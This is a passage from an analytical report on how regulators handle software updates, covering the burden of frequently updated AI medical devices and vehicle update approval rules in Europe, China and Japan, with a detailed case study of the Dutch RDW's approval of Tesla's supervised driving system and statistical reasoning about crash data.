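Translating a decline into harm to patients is harder still. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* covers devices that the FDA had authorized by early December 2025. If researchers have not measured how much a device improves patients' health, they cannot calculate how much benefit patients lose when its next version arrives five months late.

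### The burden of changing versions

Frequent updates have a drawback even if every one is an improvement and none has to wait. Hatherley and Sparrow argue that doctors have to learn how far to trust a system, so that they neither ignore useful warnings nor stop checking for themselves. A doctor whose system changes slightly every few weeks may never learn this.

Suppose a program misses 10 of every 100 collapsed lungs, all of a kind that radiologists have learned to look for. The radiologists catch eight of those, so two are missed overall. An update then misses only eight, but of an unfamiliar kind, and the radiologists catch four. The program has improved, but the hospital now misses four collapsed lungs instead of two until its staff learn the new weaknesses. If learning takes two months, a yearly update causes two months of extra misses a year, while monthly updates would never let the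 staff catch up.

Hatherley and Sparrow concede that medicine changes all the time, and that doctors who work at several hospitals already cope with different equipment. They worry that software can change faster than people can adapt. The argument is plausible, but they offer no measurements of how long doctors need to adjust or how many errors doctors make in the meantime. Both probably depend on the task. Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, point out that surgeons may have no time to check a recommendation before they make an irreversible cut. For software that guides surgeons during an operation, they propose that monitoring include the users' competence.

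Updates can also complicate conversations with patients. A doctor who does not know what changed between two versions may struggle to explain why the advice has changed, or what would have led to a different recommendation. This can happen even if the doctor is right to rely on the new version because it is more accurate. If the software scores a patient's scans every year, the score might also rise after an update even though the disease has not progressed.

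Hatherley and Sparrow think updates to software that only advises doctors would not usually affect informed consent, since doctors rarely have to tell patients which tools they used. Consent matters more when the software helps deliver the treatment, as in robotic surgery. If such a system keeps learning, patients may need to know that it could suddenly get worse or develop a bias.

Using separate versions at each hospital can be unfair if some patients get a better tool than others, but so can using a single version. In the pneumothorax experiment, the original NIH model scored 0.835 at NIH and 0.645 in Boston, while the updated one scored 0.691 and 0.883. If both hospitals used the same version, patients at one of them would get a much worse tool. With separate versions, the scores would be 0.835 and 0.883, but the versions would need extra monitoring.

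Users may not expect any of these drawbacks. In *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies*, an interview study about software for detecting skin cancer, family doctors and patients assumed that regular updates would be standard and would steadily improve the software. Few commented on how the updates would be regulated. A maker could partly meet that expectation by combining several improvements into one yearly release and explaining the changes to users. Patients would get some improvements months later, but doctors would have time to learn each version.

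## How Europe, China and Japan approve vehicle software updates

A carmaker can send new software to hundreds of thousands of cars within days. Europe, China and Japan all require permission before release for some updates and leave the rest to the carmaker. As with medical devices, much depends on who decides whether an update needs permission.

### Europe audits the maker's procedures

Most European countries belong to a 1958 United Nations agreement under which they accept one another's type approvals. *UN Regulation No. 156*, in force since January 2021, sets the agreement's rules for software updates. It covers cars, buses, trucks, trailers and farm vehicles that can receive updates, and the EU has made it part of its own approval requirements.

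Under the regulation, an authority first audits the maker's software update management system, its procedures for checking, delivering and recording updates. A maker that passes gets a certificate that lasts for up to three years. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which has also approved Tesla's driver assistance, describes the next steps in *Software updates*. Its experts carry out tests or check those done by others, and the maker can then apply for type approval of the vehicle. Existing type approvals stay valid if the certificate later expires.

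The maker must have a procedure for checking whether each update affects a type-approved system, such as the brakes or steering, and whether it adds, alters or switches on a function that the car lacked when the authority approved it. The maker must also consider whether the approval documents would need changing and whether the old test results still cover the car.

If an update changes something that an approval depends on, the maker needs to have that approval extended, or get a new one, before releasing the update. A change to the steering, for example, falls under the regulation on steering. Otherwise, the maker can release the update and keep a record of its purpose, the systems it may affect, the tests it passed and whether the maker sought approval. The authority can ask for the record but does not normally see it before the release. FDA treats minor changes to 510(k) devices in much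 the same way, but the European authority, unlike FDA, has audited how the maker decides whether an update needs approval.

It is difficult to decide whether old test results still apply to updated driving software that uses neural networks, because retraining can change how a car responds to almost any scene. On a strict reading, the old results would rarely cover the new version, while a looser reading would accept them as long as the car had the same functions and operating limits. Regulation 156 sets no numerical threshold for deciding which reading is right.

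The regulation provides for a software identification number, the RXSWIN, to help inspectors tell what software a car is running. The X stands for the number of another UN regulation, so a car may have an R79SWIN for steering and an R171SWIN for driver assistance. Inspectors can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. The maker must change it when an update leads to an extension of the approval or a new one, and must keep a register of the software versions that each number covers. Two cars with the same number can therefore run different versions if the maker concluded that the difference did not affect the approval.

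Countries are still working out how the numbers apply to cars already on the road. A document summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* interprets an amended version of the regulation as requiring a number for every approval the maker assesses during an update, unless the maker plans no updates for that system. The document also proposes that makers that don't store the numbers in the car should no longer have to declare each new software version to the authority.

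Regulation 156 also requires a limited form of rollback. If a wireless update fails or stops partway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement does not cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive worse. The maker would have to notice the problem, then classify and send out another update like any other.

### Updates to driver assistance

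*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 automation, in which the system both steers and controls speed while the driver supervises and remains responsible. It relies on Regulation 156 for the update process and adds rules for changes to the driver assistance itself.

The maker must notify the authority of any modification to the approved type, which the regulation defines by essential aspects such as the system's characteristics and design. If details in the documents have changed but significant harm is unlikely, the authority can treat the modification as a revision and reissue the relevant pages. It must treat the modification as an extension if further tests or inspections are needed, if information on the approval form itself has changed, or if the maker wants approval under a later version of the regulation. For a larger change, the authority may require a new type approval.

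The approval documents list each kind of maneuver, with its lowest and highest speeds and whether it works on highways, other roads or both. If an update lets the car start a lane change by itself, when previously the driver had to confirm each one, the maker has to change that list and show that the new maneuver meets the regulation's requirements.

Evidence for an approval comes from an audit of the maker's safety documents, physical tests on a track and public roads, and monitoring after release. Makers can also use simulations if they show that the simulations are credible. Some requirements use the word "shall", and the system must always meet these in tests. Others use "shall aim to", because traffic or weather may sometimes prevent the system from meeting them. If the system misses one of these aims in a test, the maker must explain why and convince the authority that the car is still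 free of unreasonable risk.

After release, the maker reports to the authority at least once a year. The report must include the distance driven with the system active, how often the system switched itself off, and any safety-critical occurrences, meaning crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag while the system is on. If the system changed significantly during the year, the maker must report the results for each version separately. The authority can therefore compare an update with the previous version in real traffic. The FDA's rules for most device updates do not provide for this comparison.

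But serious crashes are rare, so such a comparison will detect only a large decline. Suppose a fleet drives 500 million kilometers a year with the system on and has one safety-critical crash per five million kilometers, or 100 a year. The maker releases an update halfway through the year, after 50 crashes. If the new version is 20% worse, the authority should expect about 60 crashes in the second half, and a significance test gives

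z = (60 − 50) / √(60 + 50) ≈ 0.95,

well short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The number of crashes would have to rise to about 72, or 44% more, before the difference became statistically significant. The system's automatic shutdowns are much more common and could reveal a problem sooner, though a cautious update might cause more shutdowns and fewer crashes.

Regulation 171 also lets a maker get separate approval for software for cars already on the road. This is useful if newer cars have, for example, a better camera and need different software. The authority and the maker should avoid repeating tests where possible.

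### The new UN rules for driverless cars

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for cars that drive themselves without supervision, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). On July 30, the United Nations (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, to the countries in the 1958 agreement. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of those countries object. The forum also prepared a parallel global technical regulation under a separate agreement that includes the United States and China.

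Makers will have to run a safety management system and present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. This approach relies less on a fixed list of tests than older vehicle rules do. A safety case describes a particular version of the software, so an update can weaken it. For example, if a maker has used test results to argue that its car detects cyclists at night, retraining the perception model could undermine that part of the case even though the car has gained no new function. The maker would then need to repeat those tests, but its evidence about other parts, such as the backup brakes, might still hold.

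The UN rules for more limited automation are a possible model for the paperwork for driverless cars. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, already has its own software identification number, and GlobalAutoRegs summarizes a proposal to align the update requirements of Regulations 157 and 171 with Regulation 156. If authorities treat driverless cars the same way, the maker would decide first whether an update affects the approval. That decision would be riskier than it is for driver assistance, because there may be no driver to correct a mistake.

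### China's four classes of update

China does not belong to the 1958 agreement. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) decides which vehicles manufacturers may sell, and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) oversees recalls. On February 25, 2025, they issued a joint notice on cars with driver assistance and wireless updates. The notice sorts updates into four classes, according to the law firm CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*.

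| Update | What the maker must do |
|---|---|
| Leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged | File the update with the agencies, then release it |
| Changes the main technical parameters | Get a product change permit and file the update before release |
| Concerns autonomous driving functions | Get a permit under the rules for admitting vehicles to the market |
| Fixes a defect or carries out a recall | Follow the recall rules and immediately stop making and selling the defective cars |

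The main technical parameters are a list of features the maker submits when it applies to sell a car. The notice extended the list to include how the car senses its surroundings, what its driving and parking assistance can do, and how it interacts with the driver. Makers had until June 1, 2025, to supply the new details for cars already on the market.

Whether an update falls into the first or second class depends on this list, so two updates with similar risks can be treated differently. Adding automatic parking would probably change a listed parameter and require a permit. Retraining the network that recognizes pedestrians might change none if the car kept the same sensors and functions, and the maker could then release the update after a filing. The retrained network could still cause more deaths than automatic parking if it were worse at recognizing pedestrians than the old one.

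For a new car model, the maker submits test reports to support its claims about functions and performance, along with a signed promise that the information is accurate and complete. For any update, the maker must ensure that the cars still comply with technical standards. In Europe, Regulation 156 requires a maker to be able to inform users before installing an update. A Chinese maker must also get their confirmation.

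A filing does not require approval, but it gives the regulator a chance to act. SAMR evaluates filings and inspects updates, partly to stop makers from using updates to conceal defects. Makers have an incentive to do this because they must halt production and sales if they call an update a defect fix, but may only have to submit a filing if they call it an improvement. The notice itself sets no penalties. According to CMS, existing recall law provides for fines of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan if a company fails to file required information and ignores an order to correct this. Stopping a production line costs far more. The maximum fine for obstructing a defect investigation is one million yuan, and in severe cases a company can lose its license.

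### After the Xiaomi crash

On March 29, 2025, a month after the notice, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car crashed on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three people. According to Xiaomi, driver assistance was on and the car was traveling at 116 km/h as it approached roadworks. The system warned of an obstacle and began to brake, and the driver took over. The car hit a concrete barrier within a few seconds of the warning.

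MIIT met carmakers on April 16 and told them to test driver assistance thoroughly and stop exaggerating what it could do. Reports of the meeting said that carmakers could no longer run public beta tests, in which some had recruited thousands of owners to try unfinished driving software. Reuters, citing a transcript, also reported that carmakers would need approval before improving driver assistance in cars they had already sold. The February notice requires only a filing for updates in its first class, but the Reuters report may explain the common claim that China requires approval for every update.

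The limits on beta testing protect drivers from unfinished software. They also protect other people on the road, who never agreed to take part. But a maker that can't try an update on a few thousand cars may learn of a rare fault only after sending the update to every car. A small trial with trained drivers would be safer than one with ordinary customers, though it would cover fewer roads. The February notice offers a partial substitute. After a car has received its permit, the maker sends SAMR its plans for further testing and risk assessment, and SAMR guides the tests.

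The notice also requires a maker to report a crash involving driver assistance to regulators within 48 hours, or within 24 hours if the crash injures or kills someone or attracts wide public concern. Every quarter, the maker must report how far its cars have driven with the assistance on and how often the system shut down because it failed or reached its limits.

On September 19, 2025, SAMR announced that Xiaomi would recall 116,887 SU7s because their highway assistance might not adequately recognize a hazard, warn the driver or respond in some extreme situations. Xiaomi would fix the fault with a free wireless update. The announcement came 174 days after the March crash, but some of that time may have gone into investigating the fault and testing the fix, so it does not measure how long SAMR took to review the update. The recall also does not prove that the software caused the crash.

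In August 2025, SAMR and MIIT published a further draft notice for comment. It would bar makers from sending users software they had not fully tested, and tighten control of driver-assistance advertising. A mandatory national standard took effect for new vehicle types on January 1, 2026, and requires an update management system similar to the one in Regulation 156. Chinese makers of these cars therefore need audited procedures as well as the filings and permits.

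China is also developing stricter rules for the third class. In December 2025, MIIT gave its first conditional permits for cars that drive themselves in some situations but may ask a person to take over (Level 3). It limited these cars to particular roads and speeds. A mandatory standard followed on July 30, 2026. It covers Level 3 and Level 4, in which the car needs no human backup within its operating limits. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard will apply to new types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. It will require, for example, that a Level 3 car bring itself to a condition of minimal risk if the person in it does not take over when asked. Updates to the car's self-driving functions will have to preserve that ability.

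### Japan's permission for software modifications

Japan belongs to the 1958 agreement and accepts certificates under Regulation 156, but it also has its own permission system for certain updates. Parliament created the system in 2019 because carmakers could modify very large numbers of cars remotely, which lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote the old vehicle law. The system took effect on November 23, 2020.

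In Japan, anyone who wants to wirelessly change the software in an automated driving device or similar equipment needs the transport minister's permission if the change could make the car violate national safety standards, according to an outline from the transport ministry (MLIT). This includes sending out software for owners to install themselves. MLIT gives parking assistance and automatic lane changing as examples of functions that such an update might add. A separate public agency carries out the technical review.

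MLIT's *自動車の特定改造等の許可制度を本年11月より開始します* (2020) lists three conditions for permission. The applicant must be able to manage updates and cybersecurity properly, it must have an organization that can correct faults caused by the update, and the modified cars must meet the safety standards. After receiving permission, the applicant must keep records, watch for cyberattacks, and tell owners what the update does and how to use any new functions.

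The ministry's detailed procedure, *自動車の特定改造等の許可実施要領について*, last amended in September 2023, sets out two steps. The applicant first gets a certificate of its ability to manage updates, or shows that it already has the equivalent certificates and approvals under Regulation 156 and its companion on cybersecurity, Regulation 155. It then applies for permission for a particular program by identifying the cars that will receive it, showing that they will still meet the standards, and describing its own tests to the technical reviewers.

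Under this procedure, a maker that has obtained approval for new cars with the same software can use that approval as evidence that the older cars will comply, without presenting its tests to the reviewers again. This saves work when old and new cars have the same equipment. It would be riskier if the older cars had worn sensors or slower computers, so the evidence has to cover every part of the car that the update modifies.

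Minor changes do not need this permission. A change in a device's performance counts as minor if it would not require a new approval, or a fresh review of compliance, under Japan's rules for approving new vehicles and components. This is a sensible way to treat old and new cars alike, but the permission requirement will not cover any risk that the rules for new cars do not cover. If a maker can put a retrained model into new cars without further review, it can also send that model to old cars without permission.

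Companies other than the carmaker can apply if the carmaker agrees and sets out the conditions, so a software company could take responsibility for improving another company's cars. Applicants promise to collect information about faults and correct them quickly, and the ministry can demand reports or inspect their premises. If details in the application later change, the applicant has until 30 days into the next quarter to notify the ministry, so a change on January 2 could go unreported until the end of April.

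### One update under three systems

A carmaker might retrain its highway assistance to recognize roadworks barriers earlier without changing the car's sensors, functions or top speed. The driver would still have to supervise.

In Europe, the maker would have to decide whether the old tests still covered the car and whether the change affected an essential aspect of the system. If the change did, the authority could choose between new paperwork and new tests. In China, the maker could probably release the update after filing it and getting owners' consent. In Japan, the maker would need permission only if the same change to a new car would require a new approval or review. If the update also let the car change lanes by itself, the maker would probably need prior permission in all three places.

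| | Europe | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies the update first | The maker, using audited procedures | The maker, using the official list of parameters | The maker, using the rules for new vehicles |
| Evidence for a change that needs permission | Safety documents and any tests the authority requires | Updated parameters, with tests of changed functions | Proof of the applicant's ability and of the cars' compliance |
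| Urgent fixes | No separate route in Regulation 156 | Recall rules, with a halt to production and sales | No separate route in the 2023 procedure |

In all three systems, the maker classifies an update first, and the regulator may not learn of a mistake until later. China's filing requirement reduces this problem with little extra work, because SAMR can look at updates that the maker considers harmless, while European authorities usually have to ask for the maker's records. However, China's list of parameters is a poor guide to how well a neural network drives. European rules at least require the maker to consider whether its old tests are still valid. A stronger system than either would require makers to send the regulator a short notice of every update and would classify updates by how they change the vehicle's behavior.

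The differences matter most when the version in use is dangerous. Suppose the maker retrained its software because the old version had driven into barriers. China would treat the update as a defect fix, and the maker would have to stop selling the affected cars. If the fix changed the main technical parameters, the maker could not resume production until it had a permit. These rules keep additional dangerous cars from reaching buyers, but people who already own one remain at risk until they receive the update. The notice is less clear about whether the maker also needs a permit before sending those owners a fix that changes the parameters.

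Europe and Japan classify urgent fixes like any other update. A small correction can be quick if it doesn't affect an approval or counts as minor, but a larger one might have to wait while the authority checks it. The maker could switch off the dangerous function in the meantime, but under Regulation 156 even an update that disables a function needs an assessment. A regulator could shorten the wait by agreeing in advance that makers may disable driver assistance in an emergency and report it immediately. Disabling it could still cause harm, for example if steering assistance stopped in a bend, so the agreement should specify how and when the function shuts down.

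These systems also do little to prevent bio-creep. Regulation 171 defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven car in similar conditions. An update could therefore make a very good driver-assistance system noticeably worse without creating unreasonable risk. China and Japan require compliance with technical standards, which likewise set a minimum. None of the three systems has a general non-inferiority margin. Before release, makers could run the old and new versions on the same recorded drives and report how often each misses a barrier or brakes for no reason. This would reveal small declines in performance that crash statistics would take years to detect.

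## Tesla's driver assistance in the Netherlands

On April 10, 2026, RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands. The Netherlands was the first European country to approve the system, according to Reuters' *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe* (2026). By December, 11 other EU countries had accepted it, and EU governments were preparing for a possible vote on EU-wide approval. In Europe, Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

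### What the system does

The system steers, brakes and accelerates on highways and city streets. RDW emphasizes that a car with the system "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road and be able to take over immediately, and sensors check that they do. If a driver repeatedly stops paying attention, the car warns them and eventually disables the system temporarily.

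Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), describes the driver's monitoring and intervention as the main way of managing the system's risks. It adds that intervening can be difficult because a driver who notices a mistake must first move their hands to the wheel, which the system may be turning at that moment. Tesla's manual warns that the car may suddenly make unexpected maneuvers. The risk therefore depends on people's reactions as well as the software's driving, and an update can affect both. If a new version makes fewer mistakes, drivers may become less attentive and catch fewer of those that remain.

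### Approval by exemption

Tesla's system does not fully comply with Regulation 171, the UN rules for driver assistance. The company therefore used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which lets an authority approve new technology that is incompatible with existing rules. Ford had already used this route for BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on motorways.

*ADAS L2 developments*, by two RDW officials (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), explains why end-to-end systems like Tesla's need exemptions. Conventional driver assistance has separate steps for sensing the road, planning a maneuver and carrying it out. An end-to-end system is one large machine-learning model that turns sensor data directly into commands for the car. For example, a rule may require a lane change to begin within a set number of seconds after the indicator comes on. Engineers can write that limit into a conventional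 system's planning step, but an end-to-end model learns its timing from examples. It may also respond differently each time a tester repeats a maneuver, so the usual pass-or-fail tests work less well.

Traficom lists other departures from the rules. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel outside motorways, and the system can match the car's speed to the surrounding traffic when it cannot reliably determine the speed limit.

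To get an exemption, a maker must explain why the technology is incompatible with the rules and describe its effects on safety and the environment. It must also present test results proving that the technology is at least as safe as it would be if it met those rules. Much of the later dispute comes from this standard, which requires the maker to show that the system is no more dangerous than driver assistance that follows the rules, but not that it prevents crashes.

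An approval under Article 39 is provisional and applies only in the country that grants it. Other EU countries may recognize it while they wait for an EU-wide decision.

### Eighteen months of assessment

Responding to a message from Tesla, RDW (2025) said it expected Tesla to demonstrate in February 2026 that the system met the required standards. RDW granted the approval about two months after that date, and more than 18 months after it began testing.

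The assessment began with Tesla's organization, safety documents and simulation software, and continued with tests on tracks and public roads. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing, including in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometers driven with the system in Europe. It compared the test cars with the most recent Teslas that lacked the system but met European safety rules. RDW's data experts checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed its statistical analysis.

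RDW did far more than check Tesla's paperwork, but it has not published the results of the comparison. The comparison cannot have relied on serious crashes, because 1.8 million kilometers is too short a distance to measure how often they happen. At the rate assumed earlier, one safety-critical crash per five million kilometers, the test cars would be expected to have 0.36 crashes. RDW must have used more frequent events, such as hard braking or corrections by the driver, but it has not said which.

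Traficom mentions that Tesla's own drivers have tested the system in Finland for several years. If trained employees also drove most of the 1.8 million kilometers, they probably caught mistakes that an ordinary owner would miss. RDW does not specify how much of that distance the cars covered with the software version it approved.

RDW's conclusion became more cautious. In April it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it said the system was "at least as safe", which is enough for Article 39.

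In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW safety statistics from its own publications, which independent researchers considered misleading (NL Times, *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process*, 2026). The next day, infrastructure minister Vincent Karremans told parliament that people could reasonably question those figures, but that RDW had not based its approval on them. When a member of parliament asked to see the evidence RDW had used, Karremans replied that it might contain trade secrets and did not promise to share it (Tweede Kamer, *Vragenuur*, debate record). RDW denied that Tesla had supplied misleading data (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026).

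Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* that, according to emails Reuters later obtained, Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000. This pressure does not prove that RDW gave in, and the review took more than 18 months, so it was not rushed. But outsiders cannot judge for themselves while the results are secret. RDW could publish the events it counted, the distances driven and the size of the difference without revealing how Tesla's software works.

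### What happened to later versions

Tesla gives each release two numbers, one for the car's software and one for the driving system within it. The Next Web (2026) identifies the approved car software as 2026.3.6. A Dutch owner who received this release reported in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Europe* (2026) that it contained version 14.2.2.5 of the driving system.

Most of the evidence about later releases comes from Tesla owners and enthusiasts who track software versions. The accessories shop BASENOR relays their findings in *Tesla Quietly Adds FSD V14.2.2.5 in Europe* (2026), *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 Expands + EU Branch Merge Begins* (2026) and *Tesla Update 2026.21.100* (2026).

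| Date in 2026 | Release in the Netherlands | Public information about its approval |
|---|---|---|
| April | 2026.3.6, with driving version 14.2.2.5 | Covered by the approval of April 10 |
| April 17 | 2026.3.7, a follow-up that confirmed the system was enabled | None from RDW |
| June 6 | 2026.17.5, with driving version 14.2.2.6 | None from RDW |
| July 10 | 2026.21.100, still with driving version 14.2.2.6 | None from RDW |
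| November 3 (approval date) | New name and a lower limit on speeding | RDW assessed and approved the changes, and left the original approval as it was |

RDW's June account of the approval does not mention version 14.2.2.6 of the driving software, which Tesla had begun releasing 11 days earlier. Under Regulation 156, the maker first decides whether an update affects an approval, so Tesla may have recorded its reasons in its own files and then released the version. Alternatively, RDW may have assessed it without announcing this. Gouweleeuw and Mostert include the effect of software updates on the exemptions among the matters to assess after approval, but they do not specify who assesses it or whether an update's release has to wait for the assessment.

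That is a large gap in the public record for an end-to-end system, because retraining the model could change the behavior for which Tesla needed an exemption, even if the list of functions stayed the same. If RDW published a short notice for each driving version, with the reason it did or did not need approval, people could see how the rule works in practice.

The November update is the only later one for which RDW's decision is public. Drivers had been able to let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. At Tesla's request, RDW approved a cut to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). On a road with a limit of 80 km/h, the highest setting fell from 120 to 88 km/h. The margin also resets to zero each time the car starts. *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (IT之家, 2026) reports that RDW found that the changes would not harm the system's driving or have unexpected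 effects, and that the existing approval therefore needed no amendment. RDW informed nine other EU countries that relied on its approval.

So a regulator can review an update before release without issuing a new approval. This suits a change that mainly restricts what the car can do, but would be less suitable for a retrained driving model because unexpected effects are much harder to rule out.

### How far Europe lagged behind

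The longest delay came before April 2026, while European owners still had no version of the driving system. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla update 2026.2.9 in Europe shows FSD v14-like blue underglow* describes a release that gave North American cars version 14.2.2.5 of the system but gave European cars only the rest of the software. Dutch owners then started with a version number that American drivers already had.

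Tesla began releasing version 14.3 in the United States in April, as car software 2026.2.9.6, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*. By early June, some American cars had version 14.3.3, while Dutch cars were only moving to 14.2.2.6. Judging by version numbers alone, the Netherlands was about two months behind.

Comparing version numbers may be misleading, however. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the first Dutch version was 14.3 under another name. If he was right, there was almost no lag at launch. RDW warns that American and European versions are not directly comparable, because they differ in software and functions.

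It is also unclear how much of the later gap was due to RDW. American carmakers can release updates without prior approval, and Tesla might have moved faster in Europe under such a rule. But Tesla had to adapt its software to European roads and laws, and it may have chosen to test new versions in its largest market first. Without the date on which Tesla submitted each update, nobody outside Tesla and RDW can separate the regulator's delay from Tesla's own. There is also no public evidence that version 14.3 would have been safer than 14.2 on Dutch roads, so the lag's effect on safety is unknown.

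### What 24 million kilometers can show

For now, RDW requires monthly reports from Tesla instead of the usual yearly ones, and it can investigate or impose measures if the data show a problem. In late November, RDW's approvals manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, said the authority follows the system almost in real time, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026).

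Serious crashes are still too rare for RDW to learn much from monthly counts. If the fleet drives ten million kilometers a month and has one serious crash per five million, RDW should expect two a month. Chance alone would produce four or more in about one month in seven, so a doubling in a single month would not clearly indicate a problem with an update.

In June, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometers in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". "Relevant incidents" might include any crash that injured someone or set off an airbag, or only crashes that RDW blamed on the system. A car that ran a red light without hitting anyone might not count under either definition.

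Suppose that RDW meant all crashes with an injury or an airbag, and that there were none. If such crashes occur at random, at an average rate of r per million kilometers, the chance of having none in 24 million kilometers is

e^(−24r).

At a rate of one crash per eight million kilometers, r is 0.125 and the chance of no crashes is about 5%. A record with no crashes would therefore make a higher rate unlikely.

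How good that record is depends on how often similar cars crash without the system. If they have one such crash per five million kilometers, they would have about five in 24 million kilometers, and zero would be strong evidence that the system helps. If they have one per 50 million kilometers, there would be a 62% chance of zero even if the system made no difference. Deaths are rarer still, so the Dutch figure is very weak evidence about the system's effect on them.

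RDW has not published a comparison group for this period. A fair one would be similar Teslas with similar drivers on the same kinds of road. The roads matter because owners choose when to switch the system on. If they use it mainly on quiet motorways, it will have fewer crashes per kilometer than ordinary driving even if it is no safer.

RDW's wording also leaves it unclear whether the system was on for the whole distance. The total is about 600 kilometers per car in roughly two months, which seems low for all the driving these cars did and suggests that the figure covers only use of the system. RDW's 24 million kilometers is about the same as the 15 million miles Tesla reported for almost the same period, so RDW may well have got its number from Tesla. EVXL's *Dutch Minister Backs RDW On Tesla FSD* (2026) found RDW's figure suspicious because it mistakenly took Tesla's to be lower.

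EVXL makes the stronger point that a clean record over this distance reflects the driver and the software together, because a driver who corrects a dangerous mistake prevents an incident. To judge the software, RDW would also need to know how often drivers had to step in. If an update doubled the number of corrections needed but drivers made them all in time, the crash record would not change.

By late November, RDW was claiming that no relevant incident had required it to intervene. This claim is even harder to interpret because it depends on RDW's own threshold for acting. NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) notes that RDW's update did not include figures for the distance driven with the system active or for how often drivers intervened. Tesla's monthly reports may contain both. Publishing these figures separately for each software version would show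 whether updates were reducing driver interventions.

### The dispute over EU-wide approval

Three days after the Dutch approval, news broke that RDW had notified the European Commission of its plan to seek approval for the whole EU (Alvarez, 2026, *Dutch regulator RDW notifies EU of plan to approve Tesla FSD (Supervised)*). The Technical Committee for Motor Vehicles, in which every member state has a vote, makes the decision. Approval needs the support of at least 15 countries that together have at least 65% of the EU's population.

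Traficom explains that if the Commission authorizes the exemption, it must also adapt the general rules to the new technology. After about two years, any manufacturer, not just Tesla, could use the adapted rules.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels-based road safety group, argues in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that research has found no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents crashes that mandatory features, such as automatic emergency braking, would not. It asked RDW to publish evidence of such a benefit. It also asked how the car would respond to a driver holding a phone, and how RDW had assessed the risk that people would trust the system too much after months of use. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC criticizes a procedure that could let a committee extend one country's approval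 to all of Europe in a closed meeting.

ETSC is asking for more than Article 39, which requires only equivalent safety. But RDW claims that correct use of the system "makes a positive contribution to road safety", so it is reasonable to ask for the evidence. RDW may already have some, because its comparison used recent Teslas that met European safety rules, which should have the mandatory features ETSC mentions. The results could support or weaken RDW's claim.

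In June, Sweden's transport authority urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits, Vimal (2026) reports in *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*. According to Traficom, Tesla justified the feature by saying that the system sometimes misreads the limit and would otherwise drive too slowly, and that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic. Both can happen, but neither seems to require a setting as high as 50%. Taken literally, Sweden's demand also rules out the new 10% cap.

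Germany offered to vote for approval if Tesla changed the system's name and capped the speed setting at 10%, IT之家 reports, and the November update did both. Germany's transport ministry (BMV) supports prompt approval across Europe in its *Aktueller Stand bei der Genehmigung eines Tesla-Assistenzsystems*. Germany's vote is especially valuable under the 65% rule because of its large population. To win votes, Tesla thus accepted a restriction that RDW had not imposed in April. Dutch drivers could use the higher setting during the seven months in between.

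In June, Finland's Traficom was still examining how the system would handle icy roads and overtaking on winding highways, although it thought the software often made safer decisions than a human driver. Finland recognized the Dutch approval on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026), a week after the speed change.

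The committee discussed the system at two earlier meetings without voting. The draft agenda for December 15 is the first to mention a possible vote, but it does not guarantee one (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*). The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on November 10, but a letter from the Commission indicates that everyone involved still considers technical changes necessary to resolve safety concerns (Jakobi, 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving*). *Tesla FSD* (Matta, 2026) reported on December 4 that the Commission was still demanding changes, while Musk hoped for approval that month.

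The 24 million kilometers were driven on the software that Dutch cars ran in spring 2026, but the committee may vote on a version with different warnings, speed settings or driving behavior. If that version restricts speeding, the older data probably give a conservative estimate of its safety. A retrained driving model would need new tests because it might drive differently.

If the committee rejects the system, the existing national approvals will expire after six months. Some governments have waited to approve the system partly because of this risk. Luxembourg's mobility minister, Yuriko Backes (2026), told parliament in June that her country would wait for the EU's decision, because owners could no longer count on using the system in its current form if the EU refused it.

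## Correcting vehicle software after release in the United States

Under self-certification, carmakers in the United States need no approval for an update, so American Tesla owners did not have to wait for a vote like the one planned in Europe. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tries to find harmful updates after release and get them repaired.

### Recalls without a trip to the garage

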